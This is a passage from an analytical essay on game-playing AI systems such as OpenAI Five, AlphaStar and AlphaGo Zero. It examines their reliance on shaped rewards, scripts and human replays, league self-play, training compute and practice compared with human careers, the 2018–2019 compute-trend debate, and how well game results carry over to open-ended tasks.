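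OpenAI tested how much the hand-set reward table mattered by running a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing. The network improved much more slowly, but it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules and 254 for the version that beat OG. An earlier test on the one-on-one bot gave a similar result. When rewarded only for winning and losing, it trained about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level of 70, against 90 for the best bot. A network could therefore learn a good deal of Dota 2 without the table. Nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it's unclear whether a network trained this way could have reached OG's level.

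### How far ahead the training reached

Because OpenAI Five did not look ahead, any long-term planning had to come from training. PPO counts later rewards for less than immediate ones, and the "horizon" is the delay at which a reward counts for about 37% of its full value. A tower that falls in six minutes counts for about 14% with a three-minute horizon and about 61% with a twelve-minute horizon.

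Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Each increase raised its win rate against the starting version, though by less each time, up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between six and twelve minutes. The longest horizons may not have been necessary, however, because when OpenAI retrained the system from scratch, the new version overtook the old one with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes.

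### Seventeen heroes and four scripts

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also banned four items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering. Much of the game's variety comes from its heroes, so people who followed Dota 2 saw the small pool as the most serious restriction.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI could have removed the limit on heroes. In April 2019, OpenAI reported that going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, but that several weeks of training with up to 25 had brought the new heroes only to about the 95th percentile of human players. They were improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match with OG. OpenAI did not know why, but its guesses included too small a network and too little training time. It also had to remove one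 of the 18 heroes when a game update changed that hero's abilities.

Berner and colleagues later tried 80 heroes from the start of training, and early progress was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggested that the full system might need about 20% more training, but warned that the slowdown could get worse later. The two results may be compatible, because in the earlier attempt new heroes joined games in which the network had already mastered the others. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a hero "when everyone else has mastered theirs".

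*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system built by a team at the Chinese company Tencent for *Honor of Kings*, a game of the same type as Dota 2. It played 40 heroes, which allows over 40,000 times as many line-ups as OpenAI Five's 17. Training on random combinations of all the heroes from the start had gone badly in the team's own experiments, as it had in OpenAI's. So the team divided the 40 into four groups of ten, trained a separate network on one fixed line-up from each group, trained a single network to imitate all four, and only then mixed the heroes freely. The final system won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against players of the highest rank. This suggests that OpenAI Five's small pool reflected limits of time and method more than limits on what such networks can learn. However, the evidence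 comes from a different game, and 40 heroes is still far short of Dota 2's 117.

Four parts of OpenAI Five's play did not come from the network at all. People had written scripts for them:

- which of a hero's abilities to improve, and in what order
- which items to buy
- which items to keep ready for use and which to hold in reserve
- how to steer the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

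OpenAI scripted most decisions at first and gradually handed more of them to the network. Each handover took engineering work and could go wrong. When the team first let the network control "buyback", which means paying gold to revive a dead hero at once, the network used it worse than the script had. It then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. The team had to give the network control of buyback in a slowly rising share of games. Berner and colleagues thought the agent would have been stronger without the remaining scripts, but left them in because it had already beaten the world champions.

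The item scripts also contained the only human game data in OpenAI Five. During training, OpenAI varied each hero's shopping list by inserting items that people usually buy for that hero.

Berner and colleagues fed OpenAI Five numbers instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing. The numbers included only what a human player could find out, and left out a few small things that people can see. But the network received everything at once, while a person has to click around the map and open menus. The final version's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 that laboratories measure for people.

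### AlphaStar started from human games

Vinyals and colleagues listed the ways in which OpenAI Five's task was easier than AlphaStar's: simplified rules, a subset of the heroes, some hard-coded behaviour, hand-designed rewards and no camera to control. AlphaStar played all three races and made its own purchases, and its main reward was the result of the game. Its human knowledge came mostly from recorded games.

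AlphaStar's network received a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units with their properties, and used an LSTM for memory. Each action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. There were about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with at most about 80,000 on a typical step in Dota 2.

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each action a player took, as AlphaGo's first policy network had done with Go moves. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players, which raised its win rate against StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" program from 87% to 96%.

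DeepMind tested this imitation-only version on the public server, where it played like a good amateur. Its average rating was 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning through self-play then raised the average to about 6,050, above 99.8%.

DeepMind also used the human games after imitation had ended. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The company also summarised the strategy in each recorded game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a randomly drawn summary. During matches, AlphaStar chose its strategy without a summary.

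The ablation on human data gave the largest differences in the paper. Vinyals and colleagues ran it on a single map with a single race, and measured each version's Elo rating on a scale where a program that never acts has a rating of 0:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
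| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The version without human data was weaker than StarCraft II's built-in "Very Easy" program, which is designed for beginners and had a rating of 418 on this scale. Starting from imitation of human play was not enough either, because reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The penalty that kept the agent close to human play added a further 380.

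DeepMind's explanation was that an agent has to take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. An agent that already fights well with ground units will do badly at first in any game where it tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to fly them. Training therefore steers it away from aircraft. Random attempts will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. DeepMind thought a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

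The ablation runs were much shorter than the full training, so they do not rule out that a version without human data could have become strong. But replays do seem to have been generally necessary at the time. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later attempt to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computation. That attempt also began with human replays (309,571 of them).

In a Reddit discussion of the paper, the pseudonymous writer gwern criticized the summaries of human strategies, saying that giving the agent a build order "seems like a nasty hack". Another reader in the thread compared AlphaStar unfavorably with AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged that choosing what to put in the summaries took knowledge of StarCraft, and that imitation works only where there are plenty of human examples to copy.

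### Why AlphaStar trained in a league

Self-play can fall into rock-paper-scissors cycles, which in StarCraft II involve types of army. Suppose army A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If an agent builds B, so do the copies it plays against, and it learns to build A. Its opponents then build A too, so it learns C, and then B again. Each change helps it beat its current opponents, but training rewards it only for winning the current games, and nothing preserves its skill against armies its opponents have stopped using.

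This problem seems to have been smaller in Go, since AlphaZero became superhuman by playing only against its latest network. But in StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million three-way cycles among all the players that AlphaStar's training produced. In each cycle, every player beat the next at least 70% of the time.

One remedy is to play against all past versions equally often, but this wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. DeepMind instead had the agent play harder opponents more often, choosing each in proportion to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and *p* sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. For example, if *p* = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them.

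The opponents came from a "league" of three types of agent, which all started from the imitation network:

- *Main agents* were the ones that DeepMind intended to use, one for each race. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players, chosen by difficulty. The other 15% went to old opponents that they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- *Main exploiters* had the single task of beating the current main agents. When one succeeded, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation network, so that it would look for a different weakness.
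- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After adding a copy, they went back to the imitation network a quarter of the time.

A main exploiter didn't need to be a good all-round player, because even a strategy that wins only through surprise is useful if it trains the main agent to counter it. Twelve agents were in training at any time, and after 44 days the league held nearly 900 frozen copies of them.

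In the ablations of the league, main agents alone had a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Another test compared ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from DeepMind's mixture of self-play and hard past opponents. However, its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Plain self-play had made the agent strong but prone to forgetting how to beat earlier versions, which the rating alone would not have shown.

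As another training aid, the value network was given information about the opponent's hidden units. In a simplified test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed group of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without the extra information. AlphaStar did not use the value network when it played people, so it had this unfair advantage only in training.

### Camera and action limits

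In its ten wins against TLO and MaNa in December 2018, AlphaStar received information about all visible units on the map at once. The October 2019 version had to move a camera, as people do, and received only limited information about enemy units outside the camera's view. In tests against the Elite program, the camera reduced the win rate of agents trained only by imitation from 96% to 87%.

DeepMind also capped the October version at 22 actions in any five seconds, although each could count as up to three in the game's own measure. The agent had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to react to a surprise.

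Vinyals and colleagues tested tighter and looser caps on how fast AlphaStar could act. Agents with a tighter cap were weaker, but agents with a looser cap were also slightly weaker, perhaps because they spent their practice refining fast control of units instead of learning new strategies. If AlphaStar had been winning mainly by speed, a looser cap should have helped.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside the camera view more accurately than people could. The professional player TLO approved the conditions and said the games felt "very fair", but he had advised the team and was an author of the paper. Players continued to argue about AlphaStar's speed and precision, mostly over the December 2018 matches.

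### How much of the skill belonged to the engineers

The objection that people shaped the task by hand covers choices that had quite different effects.

| Choice | System | Effect | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 heroes and some banned items | OpenAI Five | Simplified the game | New heroes improved too slowly, and controlling extra units took more engineering |
| Scripted purchases, abilities and courier | OpenAI Five | Supplied human knowledge | The scripts came from early versions, and replacing them was risky |
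| Shaped reward | OpenAI Five | Supplied human knowledge and sped up training | Wins and losses came too rarely to show which decisions were good |
| Game data in place of pixels | Both | Saved computation and removed the problem of vision | OpenAI wanted to study strategy, and drawing every frame cost too much |
| Human replays and strategy summaries | AlphaStar | Supplied human knowledge | Random play would almost never find a working strategy |
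| Four maps out of seven in use | AlphaStar | Simplified the game slightly | The set of maps changed shortly before testing, and DeepMind did not retrain |
| Camera and action limits | AlphaStar | Made the game harder | People play under similar limits |

Critics can fairly complain that OpenAI Five played a simplified game. It beat OG at a smaller version of Dota 2, and OpenAI never showed that the system could play the full game at that level. The complaint hardly applies to AlphaStar's October version.

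Using game data in place of pixels saved money, but it also meant that neither system had to recognise a unit from its picture, which people do without effort and an agent in the physical world would need to do. Methods of the time could learn from pixels, as DeepMind's programs had done since 2013 on the much simpler Atari games. The objection is that the results don't show whether a system like OpenAI Five or AlphaStar could learn to see and plan together.

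Both systems used human knowledge, but it probably mattered more for AlphaStar, because the version without human data was so weak. Berner and colleagues noted that OpenAI Five had scripts for choices such as which items to buy, while AlphaStar handled similar decisions, such as the order of buildings, with statistics from human replays. People also gave OpenAI Five a list of things worth having, but it learned how to fight and move around the map without human examples. AlphaStar made every decision itself after people had shown it nearly a million games. The skeptics' claim isn't entirely right for either system, since a script that picks items can't coordinate five heroes in a battle, and AlphaStar ended up far above the players it had imitated at the start.

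Later work suggests that some of this help made up for limited practice. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a smaller real-time strategy game, in which two players spread across a grid and hunt for each other's hidden base. The agent learned only from wins and losses, without human games or shaped rewards, and played only against its current self rather than a league. It took first place in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public server, and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

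An earlier agent for the same game, by two of the three researchers, relied on human replays, shaped rewards and several agents training together, but reached only the top 25. When Straka and colleagues tested shaped rewards on the new agent, the versions with shaping led those without it by 150 Elo points after one day of training, but by only 90 after two. Shaping seems to have sped up learning, at least in this game.

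The new agent still needed one aid set by hand. In the real game the two bases start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained player almost never finds the enemy's base at that distance. So the researchers began training with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft II, with at most a few thousand possible moves per turn, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without human games.

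Claim 3 is a stronger point about generality than about who deserves credit for the wins. Applying either system to a new task would have meant rebuilding its inputs and actions and supplying a new reward table or new human examples. Vinyals and colleagues argued that most of their techniques would carry over to any task with a suitable interface. Berner and colleagues guessed that theirs could solve any continuous contest between two teams with opposed goals, provided it could be simulated "in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances".

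## How much computing power and practice the results took

All four systems practised on a scale that no person could match. Skeptics complained that the systems used too much computing power, needed too much practice, and cost too much for others to repeat the work. A system can deserve one of these complaints without the others. For example, it might need very little practice but a great deal of computing power to learn from it.

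### The figures

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), counting each addition or multiplication as one. OpenAI gives its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, when it beat OG.

The compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, is OpenAI's estimate. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) also uses it. The other compute figures below come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of such estimates. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

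| System | Training hardware | Time | Practice | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 50 GPUs for self-play refinement | 1 day for that stage | 160,000 human games, 1.3 million self-play games for refinement, 30 million for the value network | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Zero | TPUs and GPUs | 3 days, then a separate run of 40 days | 4.9 million games, then 29 million | 1.6 × 10²³ (40-day run) |
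| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 to learn | Chess 9 hours, shogi 12, Go 34 | 44 million, 24 million and 21 million games | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| OpenAI Five | Up to 1,536 GPUs to learn, about as many to choose moves, and CPUs to run the game | 180 days over ten months | About 45,000 years | 6.7 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs | 44 days | 971,000 human games, then about 1,100 years per agent | 1.1 × 10²³ |

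The compute figures do not all count the same thing. Epoch AI's own figure for AlphaGo Zero is 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times lower than OpenAI's. The numbers that Silver and colleagues published suggest why. Their large network needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to evaluate one Go position, and about three times as many to learn from one. The 40-day run therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

- *Learning:* 3.1 million updates × 2,048 positions × 1.02 × 10¹¹ operations ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰
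- *Playing the practice games:* 29 million games × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations ≈ 2.4 × 10²³

The lower estimate matches the learning alone, while the higher one evidently includes the practice games. More than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's computation therefore went into looking ahead during practice, so the criticisms of its search and of its computing power largely overlap.

AlphaZero's figure probably leaves out the games too, since 5,000 of its 5,064 chips were used to play them. Berner and colleagues say their figure for OpenAI Five, 770 petaflop/s-days, covers only the machines that did the learning, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose moves in the practice games cost about as much again, and so did the CPUs that ran Dota 2. AlphaStar's 384 chips include those used for playing and those used for learning, with half of each agent's TPUs assigned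 to each.

### Practice compared with a human career

OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, or about 394 million hours. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would reach 36,500 hours, so OpenAI Five practised about 10,800 times as long.

AlphaStar's total practice has to be calculated from its processing speed. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so it took in about 25,000 new steps a second. The agent looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so 44 days of training amounts to about 1,100 years of play for each agent, or some 260 of the careers described above. The human games it started from, at ten minutes each, add about 160,000 hours, or more than four careers.

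The gap between the program's practice and a human's was smaller in Go. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol about halfway through its three-day run, after about 2.5 million games. Carey put this at about 300 years of play, assuming an hour per game. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would finish about 55,000 games, so AlphaGo Zero needed about 45 times as many. This comparison leaves out the 1,600 simulations it ran for every move.

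These ratios somewhat overstate how efficiently people learn, since a professional also studies other players' games and has years of general experience. But the difference is far too large for this to explain.

### Compared with language models

In February 2019, two months before OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a network that learns to predict the next word of a text). According to Epoch AI, training GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI Five used. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times OpenAI Five's figure and about twice AlphaGo Zero's.

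In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) listed the 81 systems they could find that had used more than 10²³ FLOP. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. The list contained no later game-playing system, though Epoch AI's more recent estimate would put AlphaStar just over the threshold. Sixty-nine of the systems were language models.

By July 2025 the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 7,500 times OpenAI Five's figure, on 200,000 chips. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that went into training, because the money also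 pays for serving customers.

Heavy use of computing power therefore doesn't distinguish narrow systems from more general ones, because the most general systems used far more of it. A skeptic can reply that systems should be judged by how much they can do for the computing power they used. OpenAI Five used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to become skilled at one game, while GPT-3 used more but could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples of each. That comparison counts against the game systems, though nobody could have made it in 2019.

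### The argument over the trend, 2018–2019

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, while Moore's Law, with its two-year doubling, would have given sevenfold growth. OpenAI attributed most of the increase to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It concluded that people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

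OpenAI also conceded that massive computation sometimes only exposes flaws in current algorithms, and that many important results had needed little computation. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on eight processors.

AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual end point for such a series, because developers can always use more computing power on self-play by running more games. In 2017 few other tasks would have benefited from that much.

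Carey, writing two months later, argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. His calculation had four steps:

1. The computing power in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments.
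3. The most that a private company could spend on one experiment was about $20 billion, which was roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that sum in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
4. A government willing to spend 1% of America's GDP, or $200 billion, could continue for 5 to 6 years, and much cheaper specialised chips might add another 3 or 4.

But Carey still thought the trend mattered. He calculated that simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days on the median estimate, and that the trend would pass this point within 3.5 years. If an algorithm then existed that learned as efficiently as a person, it might reach an adult's abilities. However, estimates of the computation needed for the simulation ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, less than OpenAI Five had already used, to 7 × 10¹³.

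He also suggested comparing the distance from AlphaGo Zero to general intelligence with the distance from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who thought the first was greater should expect general intelligence to take more than six years.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If results had improved because computing power had grown 300,000-fold, and that growth had to end soon, progress might then slow. Each advance had also taken more computing power than people had realised, which made the methods look less impressive. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the end of the trend mattered, but asked what would follow if AI systems had already passed the brain's computing power by then.

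Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, saw reliance on computing power as a strength. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), he argued that AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a task into their systems. This helped at first but later held the systems back, and general methods that could use ever more computation overtook them. He named two such methods, search and learning, and chess and Go were two of his main examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had merely moved into the design of the networks. He added that people learn without enormous datasets, so a method that needs them must be missing something.

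AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's account well, since it overtook the version of AlphaGo that learned from human games. AlphaStar fits it less well, because it barely learned to play without human data. Sutton's argument is about which methods win in the long run, and he gives no timescale. A skeptic could accept the whole argument and still hold that the Dota 2 result showed only that enough computing power and practice can win at Dota 2.

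### What the trend did next

The trend ended almost immediately. GPT-3 did not pass AlphaGo Zero until 2020, and it used only about twice as much computing power. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest runs grew about fourfold a year, compared with tenfold earlier. If computing power had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in July 2025 would have been about 50,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

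Carey was therefore right that the trend could not last, though it ended before money could have run out. His spending ceiling now looks low. Anthropic's computing bill for late 2026 comes to almost $40 billion a year, twice what he thought a company could spend on one experiment, although the bill covers much more than one. Grok 4's training run came close to his median estimate of the computation in a human childhood, which works out at about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was more than three years later than the old trend implied.

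The pessimistic inference was less accurate. The growth of computing power slowed, but GPT-3 and then much more capable models came out in the following years.

### Could less computing power have done it?

After OpenAI Five's match with OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, network and settings. Training took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of the original's 770. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

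The original had used more computing power because the team changed the game version, the inputs and the size of the network more than twenty times over ten months. Each time, it used techniques it called "surgery" to fit the trained network into the new design without losing its skill. Berner and colleagues estimated that starting again after each major change would have taken 40 months. However, the agent trained with surgery levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached.

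The 150 petaflop/s-days are the computing power needed to repeat the result once somebody knows how. Berner and colleagues stress that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run. Even 770 petaflop/s-days is less than the discovery took, since that figure leaves out failed experiments and small studies.

Some of the computing power also went into shortening the training time. In early training, a batch of practice data eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Smaller batches might have cut the computation to perhaps a third, but training would have taken longer, and the benefit of large batches seemed to grow as the agent improved.

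Later work also reduced the computation needed in Go. OpenAI estimated in *AI and efficiency* that AlphaZero needed an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's computation to reach the same level. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF OpenGo had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks, and Wu estimated that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation.

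Wu had KataGo search only briefly for most moves in its practice games and fully for a few. This produced many more finished games for training the value estimate with the same computation. KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so it learned much more from each game than it would have from the result alone. Wu credited much of the gain to techniques that could apply to other tasks, and the rest to knowledge of Go. A developer can thus save computing power by putting in human knowledge, which Sutton warned against.

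Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), was the cheapest superhuman game program of this period. It beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em after eight days of self-play on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent, and it used no GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of OpenAI Five's. Self-play gave Pluribus only a rough overall strategy, which it refined during a game by searching a few moves ahead, and this search replaced a great deal of training.

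Pluribus reached superhuman play without much computing power, but that doesn't support the claim that these systems were general. It needed so little partly because its designers grouped similar hands and similar bets together, in a way specific to poker. AlphaZero's method needed far more computing power but worked for three games.

### Who could afford to repeat the work?

DeepMind's Hassabis said the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero cost up to $35 million, though other projects shared it. Carey estimated that the final run would have cost a customer of Google's cloud service about the same, and Google itself perhaps $3 million. In 2018 few universities could have paid either sum to check a result. Because of this problem, OpenAI recommended more public funding for academic AI research.

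This complaint has weakened more over time than the others. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices, and AlphaGo Zero's run was about one and a half times that size. Better methods reduced the cost further. A well-funded laboratory could afford Wu's 30 GPUs, and Braun's chess network needed only one machine. The cost of a result affects who can check it and how soon, but it is not evidence about whether the system was a step towards general intelligence.

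### Could less practice have done it?

The complaint about practice bears more directly on general intelligence than the one about computing power. A system that needs thousands of human careers' worth of practice for each new task cannot handle unfamiliar tasks without long retraining, however cheap its chips are. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

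Methods that saved computing power did not always reduce practice by much. Each KataGo game took less computing power than an AlphaGo Zero game, but KataGo played about 4 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero in its three-day run.

OpenAI Five was especially wasteful with its training experience, partly by design. When Berner and colleagues had the network learn from each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, early training took about twice as long. Using each piece eight times could prevent the network from learning to play competently. So the team used each piece only once. This made sense when new games were easy to generate, but it means that the 45,000 years reflect OpenAI's convenience as well as what Dota 2 required.

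Researchers who tried to reduce the amount of practice needed got much further. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), had two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games. Its median score was higher than that of human testers who had practised for about the same time. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program had used about 500 times as much play per game. Like MuZero, EfficientZero searched ahead using a learned model of the game, and it reused its stored experience many times. It needed less practice because it did more computation on each minute of play.

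EfficientZero is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not inherently need huge amounts of practice. It is weaker evidence about the four systems, because Atari games are far simpler than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, and EfficientZero still had to learn each game from scratch.

Practice on OpenAI Five's scale also depended on having a simulator. A hundred robots learning by the same method in the physical world would have to run nonstop for 450 years to get the same amount of practice.

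## The argument that games differ from open-ended tasks

OpenAI could give its agents 45,000 years of practice because Dota 2 is a program, and a laboratory with enough computers can run it thousands of times at once. Skeptics thought that games were convenient in other ways too, and they made this into a general argument:

1. Games such as Go have properties that make them easy for a program to learn.
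2. Most tasks outside games lack these properties.
3. So success at games is weak evidence that the same methods would succeed elsewhere.

The conclusion follows only if the methods needed those properties. For example, AlphaGo learned from human games, and a skeptic in 2016 could have thought they were essential, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without them. Each of the other properties needs the same check.

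### What the two video games removed

In May 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed seven convenient properties of Go in a blog post called *AlphaGo, in context*:

- *Deterministic.* The same moves always lead to the same position.
- *Fully observed.* Both players see the whole board.
- *Discrete actions.* A player picks one move from a list. A robot has to decide how hard to turn each joint, and the answer can be any value in a range.
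- *Perfect simulator.* A program can work out the exact effect of any move.
- *Short episodes.* A game ends after a few hundred moves at most, so it is easier to tell which ones mattered.
- *Clear score.* The rules settle who won, and a program can check this at once.
- *Human data.* Large collections of expert games exist, so a program need not start from nothing.

Several of these do not hold for Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The game lengths and move counts below for Go, chess and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues.

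| Property | Go | Chess | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Yes | Yes | No, chance affects damage and some abilities | Almost |
| Fully observed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discrete actions | Yes, about 250 | Yes, about 35 | Only after OpenAI divided them into 8,000 to 80,000 choices | Yes, but about 10²⁶ choices |
| Exact simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, the game itself | Yes, the game itself |
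| Short episodes | Yes, about 150 moves | Yes, about 80 moves | No, about 20,000 steps | No, thousands of steps |
| Clear score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human games to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI Five hardly used them | Yes, and AlphaStar relied on them |

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar showed that self-play could cope with hidden information, long games and enormous numbers of possible actions. Some observers had doubted this. A Quanta Magazine article updated on 6 December 2018 described StarCraft II as a game that AI still couldn't beat, and AlphaStar won all ten of its games against TLO and MaNa that month. However, neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar used tree search, so their success does not show that AlphaZero's method would have worked with hidden information.

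All four games still offered three conveniences: an exact simulator, a clear win or loss, and the ability to run many copies at once. Self-play provided a fourth, a well-matched opponent, which Karpathy's list leaves out. A robot learning to fold laundry has no comparable opponent to practise against.

Berner and colleagues drew a similar boundary. They guessed that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams with opposed goals, if hundreds of thousands of copies of it could run in parallel. The contest would not have to be deterministic, fully observed or short, and no human data would be needed. It would still have to meet the conditions self-play depends on, because opposed goals provide both the score and the opponent, and the parallel copies provide the practice. OpenAI and the skeptics largely agreed about where the methods had been shown to work, but disagreed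 about how much that limit mattered.

The role of human data is less settled, because StarCraft II seemed to require it and Go did not. In a 2016 blog post, *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, the Microsoft researcher John Langford had already pointed to exploration as the underlying problem. DeepMind's Atari program mostly took the action that looked best so far and occasionally took a random one. That is enough when a reward follows soon after an action, or when every step towards a good strategy looks like an improvement. It fails when a strategy needs many steps that look useless on their own. If a plan takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, random play will find it on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

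Langford suspected that this explained the Atari program's unimpressive results on about a quarter of its games. He noted that existing exploration methods could be exponentially more efficient, but they kept a separate record for every situation, which is impossible in a large game. Nobody had a practical version for neural networks.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar mostly worked around the problem with shaped rewards and human games, and AlphaStar's poor results without human data support Langford's argument. Both systems would have found a task with no human examples and no obvious intermediate rewards much harder.

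Langford also questioned whether AlphaGo's method would work in board games where Monte Carlo tree search had done badly, because people had known for a decade that such search was unusually effective in Go. This doubt lasted only until the following year, when AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess, one of those games.

### Tasks without a simulator

Finn objected that all the game results came from worlds a program could simulate perfectly, which was as true of the video games as of the board games. She still thought simulators had some use for robots. A simulated arm can learn basic physics, which gives it a start on learning in the real world, but it cannot learn the details of touching a surface. Self-driving cars have a related problem, because a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include, and real roads produce oddities such as a bird flying straight at the camera.

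One answer is to let the system learn a model of its surroundings and use it to practise or plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a learned model differs hugely from a perfect one, especially when reality is complex. Errors add up as a program looks further ahead. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets 50 steps in a row right about 61% of the time and 150 steps about 22% of the time. AlphaZero had no such errors because it could work out the exact result of every move from the rules.

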